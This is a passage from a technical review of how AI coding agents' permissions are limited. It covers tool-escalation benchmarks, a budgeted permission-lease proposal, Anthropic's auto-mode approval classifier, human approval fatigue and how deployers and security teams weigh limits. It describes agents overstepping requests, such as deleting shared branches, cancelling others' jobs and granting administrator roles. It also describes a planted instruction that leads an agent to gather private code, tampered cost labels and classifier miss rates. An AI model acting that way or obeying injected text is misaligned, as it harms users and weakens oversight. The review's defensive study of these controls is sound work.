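| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
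| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone reduced early use on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had almost none. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-397B, where the rate fell by 19.3 percentage points, half of its original level. The irrelevant labels produced no such reduction on any model, so the information about privilege caused the drop rather than the extra text.

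However, the benchmark stops counting switches to a powerful tool once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once. The agent still doesn't need a powerful tool at that point, because every ordinary tool works on the second call. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. It retried the first tool, which worked, only when it had both the labels and the instruction.

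The labels changed the order in which most models tried their tools more than they changed whether the models escalated. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 points while late use rose by 15.1. DeepSeek-v3.2 used a powerful tool at some point in 71.3% of scenarios with labels and 62.9% without them. The instruction raised safe completion more than the labels did, probably because it also covers what to do after an error. On five of the eight models, though, no condition raised safe completion above a third.

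A model can have a low rate of safe completion without overreaching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure to complete the task, although a security team might prefer this behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's apparent improvement is also misleading. With labels, the model called nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96, and its overall completion fell from 82.0% to 45.2%.

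Agents may follow wrong cost labels as readily as right ones. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. An attacker who could edit the labels might therefore steer an agent towards a powerful tool, so the labels must come from a source the attacker cannot change.

The experiment used simulated tools from one benchmark and ran each condition once. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of early use was 12.9% without labels, but Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9%, so the results can depend heavily on how researchers run a model. Stronger models were available by October 2026 and may behave differently.

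### Charging for access

The experiment labelled each tool with a cost but never charged the agents for using it. In a separate proposal, three of the experiment's four researchers suggest giving each agent a budget and charging it for the permissions it holds. Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea, which was first meant for people, to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. JASON proposed measuring risk in tokens, with one token representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, which would encourage people to choose safer forms of access.

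*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) developed this into a full scheme for organisations that use roles. Its main example was hospitals, because refusing access to a record can harm a patient. It cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff made 17% of all record accesses by overriding a refusal, which was too many overrides for anyone to check them all.

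Under this scheme, each employee has a budget for a set period and pays for every use of a permission. A permission outside the employee's role costs several times more. In one example, a hospital intern has 200 units for the week, and a task that costs 7 units for someone in the right role costs the intern 35. The intern can still do it in an emergency, but not many times a week. Where two roles must stay separate, the price is infinite.

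The budget also limits how much damage a dishonest employee can do. But Salim and colleagues had not tested the scheme on real users, and they warned that people might avoid access they needed or go on a spending spree before their budget expired. They also warned that a high price might reveal that a patient was famous and tempt staff to look.

Agents avoid some of these problems. Software can compare prices before every action without tiring, and a budget that refills every minute gives nobody a reason to rush at the end of the month. But the human scheme relied on fear of an audit to make employees save their budget. Agents don't have that fear, so Parkinson and colleagues would have software enforce the budget.

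### Elastic least privilege

The proposal, elastic least privilege, starts each agent with a small baseline of permissions. The agent can lease more within an outer limit, called the envelope, which its owner sets. The security team sets a ceiling that forbids certain operations and combinations altogether. A component called the issuer grants and withdraws credentials, and charges the budget for everything the agent holds above its baseline.

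The charge per minute is

ρ = s Σ h w, where s = 1/(1 − φ)

The sum covers every permission that the agent holds above its baseline. The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ is the total charge, in budget units per minute.
- w is the power of a permission. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9.
- h is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1 and rises with each earlier request, including refused ones, but the effect of each request fades with time.
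- φ is the share of the nearest forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated.
- s is the stiffness, which multiplies the whole charge as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

Under the Rule of Two, for example, a session with only untrusted input has one of the three properties, so φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5. With two properties, s = 3. A third would make the price infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request, regardless of budget, before it calculates a price.

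Stiffness applies to everything the agent has leased. If an agent is reading code at 1.5 units a minute and then gets write access to a public repository, s rises to 3 and the reading alone costs 3 units a minute. Splitting a dangerous combination of permissions into several small requests therefore doesn't make it cheaper.

More powerful permissions also have shorter leases. With the suggested settings, an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. Access ends when the lease expires or the agent gives the permission back. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every leased permission. If a permitted request needs more units than remain in the budget, the issuer refers it to the owner, who can approve extra units for that request alone.

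The agent sees what each new permission would cost and what its unused permissions are costing. When the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and any cheaper alternative.

### A build fix and a hostile issue

Parkinson and colleagues give two examples, both simulations with parameters chosen to make the mechanism visible. Neither shows how a real agent would behave. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The user has two public repositories to work on and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read issues in the public repositories, so every session starts with untrusted input.

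In the first example, the agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. It leases read access for six minutes to find the fault, at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access and finishes the repair in another six minutes. Writing to a public repository raises s to 3, and the surcharge for a second request brings the total to about 14 units a minute. The agent then returns both permissions. The cost is

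(1.5 × 6) + (14 × 6) = 93 units

If the agent had leased read and write access together for 20 minutes, there would have been no surcharge for a second request, and the cost would have been

12 × 20 = 240 units

Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions promptly. An agent that leased both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would have been charged 144 units. Reading first saves only another 51. The surcharge slightly raises the careful agent's total, which would have been 81 units without it.

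In the second example, the agent summarises issues in the other public repository, one of which contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent starts leasing read access to one private repository each minute. The session now combines untrusted input with private data, so s is 3. The surcharge grows with every request, and by the eighth repository the total has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

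After four minutes, the agent tries to open a public pull request, and the issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. The agent's remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth repository, so the issuer combines that request with the next 21 and refers them to the owner, who sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a task that should only summarise issues. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight read permissions. When the agent tries another pull request, the issuer refuses again because the session still counts as holding private data.

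The ceiling stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold, to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. Without the surcharge, the same calculation would have allowed 13 repositories.

### Objections to the budget

The prices are largely arbitrary. Parkinson and colleagues reply that their order need not be arbitrary, because GitHub and Amazon already rank operations from reading to administration. But Xu's study of Google and Microsoft permissions, described earlier, found that reasonable measures often rank two grants in opposite orders. Parkinson and colleagues add that their guarantees hold for any positive weights, but the weights and the budget still determine how much authority an agent can obtain. If the budget in the second example had been 300 units instead of 600, the agent could have leased five private repositories instead of eight,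 and the build fix would still have gone through. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* observes that earlier research concentrated on how to add budgets to access control and paid little attention to how large they should be.

An attacker can also infer from visible prices which resources are sensitive. Broad price bands would reveal less and might work just as well. In the smaller test of labels on two Qwen models, showing costs as low, medium or high reduced early use at least as much as showing exact costs did, although the sample had only 100 scenarios.

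An attacker can also use up the budget and prevent legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues class this as a loss of availability, not a failure of security, and point out that an unexpectedly empty budget is a useful warning. Deployers may be less reassured, because the budget and the surcharge are tied to the owner's credentials and carry over between sessions. Half an hour after the budget ran out in the second example, it would have refilled to only about 150 units, and the surcharge from more than 30 recent requests would still be high. The agent could not get write access for another build fix unless the owner approved it.

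Credentials outside the issuer's control are a more serious problem. The issuer can count only the permissions it has granted against the budget, but a tool may keep an old token or have its own access to other systems. If the developer's original broad token were still in the GitHub tool's settings, the issuer might record that the agent could read one repository when the tool could still write to all 50. The ceiling would also fail, because the issuer would not have counted the extra permissions. It would fail too if someone wrongly labelled a tool as unable to communicate externally. An organisation would have to find and remove the other credentials before it could rely on the budget.

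The last objection is that a charge per minute does little to limit fast actions. With a full budget at the start and no extra units from the owner, the agent can spend at most 600 + (5 × 60) = 900 units in an hour. If the session combines untrusted input and private data throughout, this is enough to hold five private repositories for the whole hour. But an agent can disclose a secret or delete a file in seconds, which uses almost none of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure, not harm. For actions that nobody can undo, they recommend a ban in the ceiling or a person's approval each time.

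## Approval by people and by classifiers

Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action helps only if people refuse the ones they should. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code used to ask users to approve nearly every command, but Anthropic has since handed most of those decisions to a second model.

### Permission and consent

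An agent can hold a permission without having the user's consent to a particular use of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code that can be on the programmer's own computer or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Its credential allowed this, but the user may have meant only the local branches.

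In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing. It tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it. The user had agreed that the agent should grant some access, but far less than that. A credential that could grant only billing roles would have prevented the error. Narrower credentials help less in the branch case, because the permissions the agent needed depended on which branches the user meant.

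In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants similarly described agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the workspace they had allowed. An approval prompt is meant to catch such cases by asking a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

### How users answer the prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts.

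Many users had also written rules to reduce the number of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or another general-purpose language, and such a program can do almost anything.

Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because most requests may be safe, as they were in the tests of Trident. Suppose that a share p of requests ought to be refused. If a user refuses a share c of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the overall refusal rate is

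r = pc + (1 − p)f

Suppose p, the share of requests that are bad, is 0.5%. A user who rejects every bad request and 2.5% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they would prefer another approach, approves about 97% of requests overall. A user who approves every bad request and rejects 3% of the harmless ones has about the same approval rate but provides no protection.

The reasons for rejection are unclear too, since a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, a rejection rate of 39% suggests that people read plans before they answer.

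Other studies point to fatigue more directly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, so designers should be wary of treating them as a sign of trust.

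### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring how often people catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

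The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that now reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring an ordinary user's approval after the classifier's would therefore have helped very little in this test.

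People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people trust the classifier. The testers were not working in their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them. Developers protecting their own files might be more alert, but even if they caught three times as many as the testers did, their rate would be only 41%, less than half the classifier's. More importantly, Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, so it may have caught 89% partly by being strict with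 all commands.

People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The people and the dangers were also different, so the comparison doesn't show whether the wording of the prompts made the difference, but it does suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

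Fewer prompts did not make the participants more careful. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were then asked about. In all, this group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions.

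Some of the overreach was not very worrying. Of the participants who decided on each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a related conclusion from simulations of approval fatigue, in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. The paper assumed how strong the fatigue was.

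### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), as a middle path between constant permission prompts and none. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. Anthropic's user guide, *permission modes*, now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, including sessions that run through other companies' clouds. Administrators can turn it off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode, as do automated runs with no mode set.

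Users can switch between six modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan, but not edit the code until the user approves |
| Auto | Whatever the rules and the classifier allow |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or has it in advance; the software refuses the rest |
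| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, apart from what explicit rules forbid and a few destructive deletions |

In auto mode, the software handles each action in this order:

1. It applies any rules that the user or organisation has written to allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. It suspends rules that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. It allows reading and most edits to files in the project folder.
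3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent is told why and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from making mass deletions in cloud storage, changing live systems or granting access rights, among many other actions. It lets the agent install software that the project already lists and push code to the repository it is working in.

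A user can lift many of these blocks by consenting in the conversation, but the consent has to be specific. To allow a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, the user has to name the branch; "you can force-push" is not enough. Each approval normally covers one action. Users can also add restrictions, such as "don't push", which the classifier enforces until they say otherwise. Such an instruction has more force than the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored, but it can still be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

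### What the classifier receives

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where a prompt injection would appear. A separate check scans those results for injections before the agent reads them.

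The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic tried including the prose and the results, but the classifier then did worse at spotting overreach. When Anthropic supplied only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

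Later versions of the classifier receive some additional facts from trusted software. These include whether there is unsaved work that a command could discard, and whether code is about to go to a public or private repository.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and can let the action through. Anthropic's results from March show the trade-off:

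| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms on ordinary work, but it also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so these results describe the first version.

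In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who bypass all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

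### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the March version on requests like the one about old branches. Its 128 prompts made the user's goal clear but left the target, the extent or the risk of the action vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far.

Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. But when the usual command was unavailable, agents sometimes achieved the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

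Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from real use. But their results do show that the classifier performs worst when consent is least clear.

The text of a command also may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes a standard two-part command. The project's build file determines what "clean" means, so the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. Neither a person nor a model can tell these cases apart by reading only the command.

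Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's environment, cuts off the network and runs the command while recording which files change, which passwords or keys the command reads and which connections it attempts. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

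Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 coding tasks in which a careless approach causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks that hide the harm inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval system | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
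|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because only the approval step differed. Both ran with an agent from the Chinese developer Z.ai and a small OpenAI model as the approver, so the results reflect auto mode's design but don't show how much protection Anthropic's own models would give. The researchers ran each task once.

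Without the report of effects, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins and still had a harm rate of 17.6%, so a stricter approver would not have solved the problem. The report lowered these rates to 1.0% and 7.8%, and added only about half a second to each approved command. However, Caper covers only shell commands, and it cannot undo anything that has already left the isolated environment, such as a message or a payment.

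### Harm and output in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in actual use. From May to June 2026, it had a model score the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

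These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, each mode could have 1,000 sessions, six of them harmful and all six flagged. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Nothing indicates that this happened, but it would be consistent with the published percentages.

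Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group. The model that graded the sessions may have made mistakes, which would matter most if they favoured one mode. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but is much weaker evidence that auto mode causes less harm.

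Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Agents may well get more done when they aren't interrupted, but the difference could also arise because keen, productive developers adopted auto mode first. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

Outside firms that Anthropic commissioned to attack the system found that it stopped most or all of their attempts, depending on the test. In one prompt injection test, however, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Willison (2026), who had warned about the lethal trifecta, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

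### Sandboxes and other products

A sandbox reduces the need for approval by limiting what a command can reach. For example, the operating system might let the agent's commands write only to the project folder and block their access to the network. The agent can then run most commands without asking anyone, because a mistake can have little effect outside that folder.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on its sandbox, which has no network access by default. Codex also has an automatic reviewer comparable to auto mode, but Wu and colleagues note that by default the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the workspace. They did not test it because most of the harm in their benchmarks happens inside the workspace and would never have reached the reviewer. Devin, another coding agent, asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security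 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That may suit people better if, as Anthropic's figures suggest, they give plans more attention.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A badly configured sandbox may also protect less than its users assume.

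Claude Code can now combine a sandbox with auto mode. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. If a command needs to contact a website, the agent names the site and the classifier reviews it together with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can access the site. This is close to a lease for a single action, and the user doesn't have to list every site in advance.

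A sandbox still cannot establish whether the user consented to an action. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands delete the project folder, since the agent has to change files there. In the branch case, cutting off the network would have protected the shared server, but it would also have stopped an agent whose user wanted the old branches on the server removed. An agent has to reach the cloud account to grant billing access, and once it can, the sandbox does not distinguish between granting a read-only role and granting an administrator role.

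Some decisions will therefore still go to a person, and a better approval prompt could make them easier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action. For the old branches, a useful prompt would list each branch by name, show that it is on the shared server and warn if nobody has another copy.

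## Why deployers and security teams want different limits

Every method described so far has a setting that somebody must choose, such as a classifier's threshold, the size of a budget or the list of actions that need human approval. A loose setting lets an agent finish more tasks, while a strict one leaves less authority for an attacker or a mistaken agent to misuse. Deployers tend to prefer loose settings and security teams strict ones, and they may disagree even when they accept the same test results.

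Incentives could explain why deployers and security teams want different limits. A deployer notices every blocked task, usually at once, while a security team answers for large losses, which very few tasks cause. If neither bears much of the harm that its preferred limit causes the other, they have good reason to ask for different limits.

The argument also assumes that reducing one kind of error increases the other. If an organisation could cut under-grants without adding over-grants, both parties would welcome the change.

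### Two weights for a blocked task

The results from Noyan's fictional company, described earlier, can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that each party scores a classifier and its thresholds by

cost = a × u + e

Here u is the share of tasks with an under-grant, and e is the average weight of over-grants per task, which Noyan calls residual risk. The factor a is the harm of one blocked task, measured in the same units as e. With a = 1, a blocked task is as bad as one unnecessary low-risk permission. With a = 10, a blocked task is slightly worse than three unnecessary high-risk permissions, which weigh 3 each. Both values of a are illustrative, and a real deployer or security team might choose quite different ones.

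| Classifier and thresholds | u | e | Cost if a = 1 | Cost if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 0.8 for all | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 3.12 |
| RoBERTa, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 2.63 |
| Haiku, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 2.31 |
| Haiku, 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 2.22 |

A security team with a = 1 would choose RoBERTa at 0.8 for all permissions, because its cost of 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69 is the lowest available. A deployer with a = 10 would choose Haiku at 0.7/0.5/0.3, where the cost is 1.10 + 1.12 = 2.22. Haiku at 0.5 for all permissions has the same cost.

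The best setting changes when a, the weight a party gives to blocked tasks, reaches about 1.8, 5.4 and 7. Two parties with weights of 2 and 5 would therefore choose the same setting, although one minds blocked tasks more than twice as much as the other.

Even parties with weights of 1 and 10 have a reasonable compromise. RoBERTa at 0.8/0.6/0.4 raises the security team's cost by 7% and the deployer's by 18%, compared with each party's own first choice. The deployer's first choice would raise the security team's cost by 78%, and the security team's first choice would raise the deployer's by 41%.

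The formula doesn't fully account for how serious each outcome is. Blocking the repair of a live outage may matter more than blocking fifty summaries, and a security team may worry more about one catastrophic leak than an average would reflect. Small differences between settings could also be due to chance, given the size of the test.

In the example, the deployer still gives some weight to risk, and the security team gives some weight to blocked tasks. Otherwise, the deployer would ask for every permission and the security team would grant none.

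### How deployers experience limits

When a classifier withholds a permission that a task needs, Noyan expects the agent to either ask the user for it or fail. Either way, the user learns of the problem immediately. Deployers also face limits before an agent starts work, when a security review delays its launch.

The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders. Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents, sponsored the survey. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 67.8% said a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped a deployment. Security concerns were also the leading reason for stalled or abandoned pilots, at 48.5%.

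Deployers don't necessarily want agents to have unlimited authority. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most companies hope to make their IT operations autonomous, but 77% are reluctant to let AI act without a person's approval.

Some companies that already use autonomous agents may be growing more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys of such companies. In July, 75% said they let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56% said so. The drop could partly reflect a different group of respondents, so it is weak evidence that companies changed their minds. But both surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of deployers want a person to review changes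 to live systems.

### Who answers for large losses

Many security chiefs expect to take the blame for an incident. Trellix, which sells security operations software, surveyed 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Insider incidents involve someone or something the company has trusted with access, and 78% of the respondents counted AI agents as insiders.

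On average, careless or malicious people caused 72% of these incidents, and AI or other autonomous systems caused 28%.

Splunk, which sells security software, found in *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) that 78% of 650 CISOs were concerned about their liability for security incidents. TechEdt's *Splunk report finds agentic AI reshaping the CISO role* puts the previous year's figure at just over half. Both figures measure worry, which may be much more common than lawsuits or dismissals, and neither is specific to agents.

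Responsibility for AI is less settled than these answers might suggest. The security specialists Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser surveyed more than 300 security professionals in 2026. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the respondents' organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet established who was accountable.

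Yu and Zeltser recruited people through an open call, and Zeltser said the answers would help them revise their free framework for AI defence. The sample may therefore over-represent people with a strong interest in the subject.

Whether large losses are rare depends on whether one counts companies or tasks. In the EMA survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope; 29% suffered measurable harm as a result, and 36% caught the problem in time. Such incidents are common among companies but can still be extremely rare among tasks.

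Suppose a company has 20 agents that each do 50 tasks a day for 250 working days, or 250,000 tasks a year in total. If the permission system blocks 11% of tasks, deployers will run into 27,500 blocked tasks that year, even if only one task in the 250,000 causes serious harm. Deployers therefore see strict limits block work every day, but could go years without seeing loose limits lead to serious harm.

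### When each side pays for the other's choice

The claim that neither side suffers much from the other's losses is the weakest part of the argument, because a breach often hurts the deployer too. When Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's live database, it harmed the people who had deployed it.

Economist Enterprise surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers whose organisations all ran agents in live environments. According to AAP, 98% of the organisations had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident, though with a figure that high, many of the incidents were probably minor. Rubrik, which supported the study, sells data backup and recovery and benefits if customers consider disruption inevitable. 90% of the leaders surveyed said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, so experience of disruption had not persuaded most of them to wait.

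A deployer has more reason to restrict an agent when the deployer would bear the damage. A sales team, for example, has a strong reason to restrict an agent that can delete only the team's own records. If the agent can also leak customer data that another department holds, much of the loss will fall on that department, the customers and the security team. The case for having someone other than the deployer set limits is therefore strongest when an agent can access data beyond the deployer's own.

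Stalled projects can hurt security teams too, because a CISO who repeatedly delays popular projects may lose influence over the next one. Expert Insights' *AI Was Supposed to Make CISOs’ Lives Easier* describes boards and chief executives pressing CISOs to adopt AI faster. In a survey reported by CIO Influence, 34% of respondents said business pressure to adopt AI faster than security could follow was one of their biggest barriers. Fewer named a shortage of skills or outdated tools.

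An abandoned project may also leave a security problem behind. In the EMA survey, organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned about 30% of their agent pilots. SecureWorld reports that most of these pilots had real credentials that nobody had cleaned up. The security team then bears the risk of the agent's permissions even though nobody benefits from its work.

Security leaders have held projects back despite these pressures. Apono, which sells access management software, commissioned a survey of 250 senior security professionals in December 2025. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most of them were slowing agent projects. Pausing deployment altogether is much less common. Only 2.5% of organisations in the EMA survey had done so over risk or governance concerns.

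### The best case for each side

Security teams can argue that they have to limit agents in advance because they detect and respond to incidents too slowly. The CISOs in Trellix's survey said it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. In the EMA survey, only 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes.

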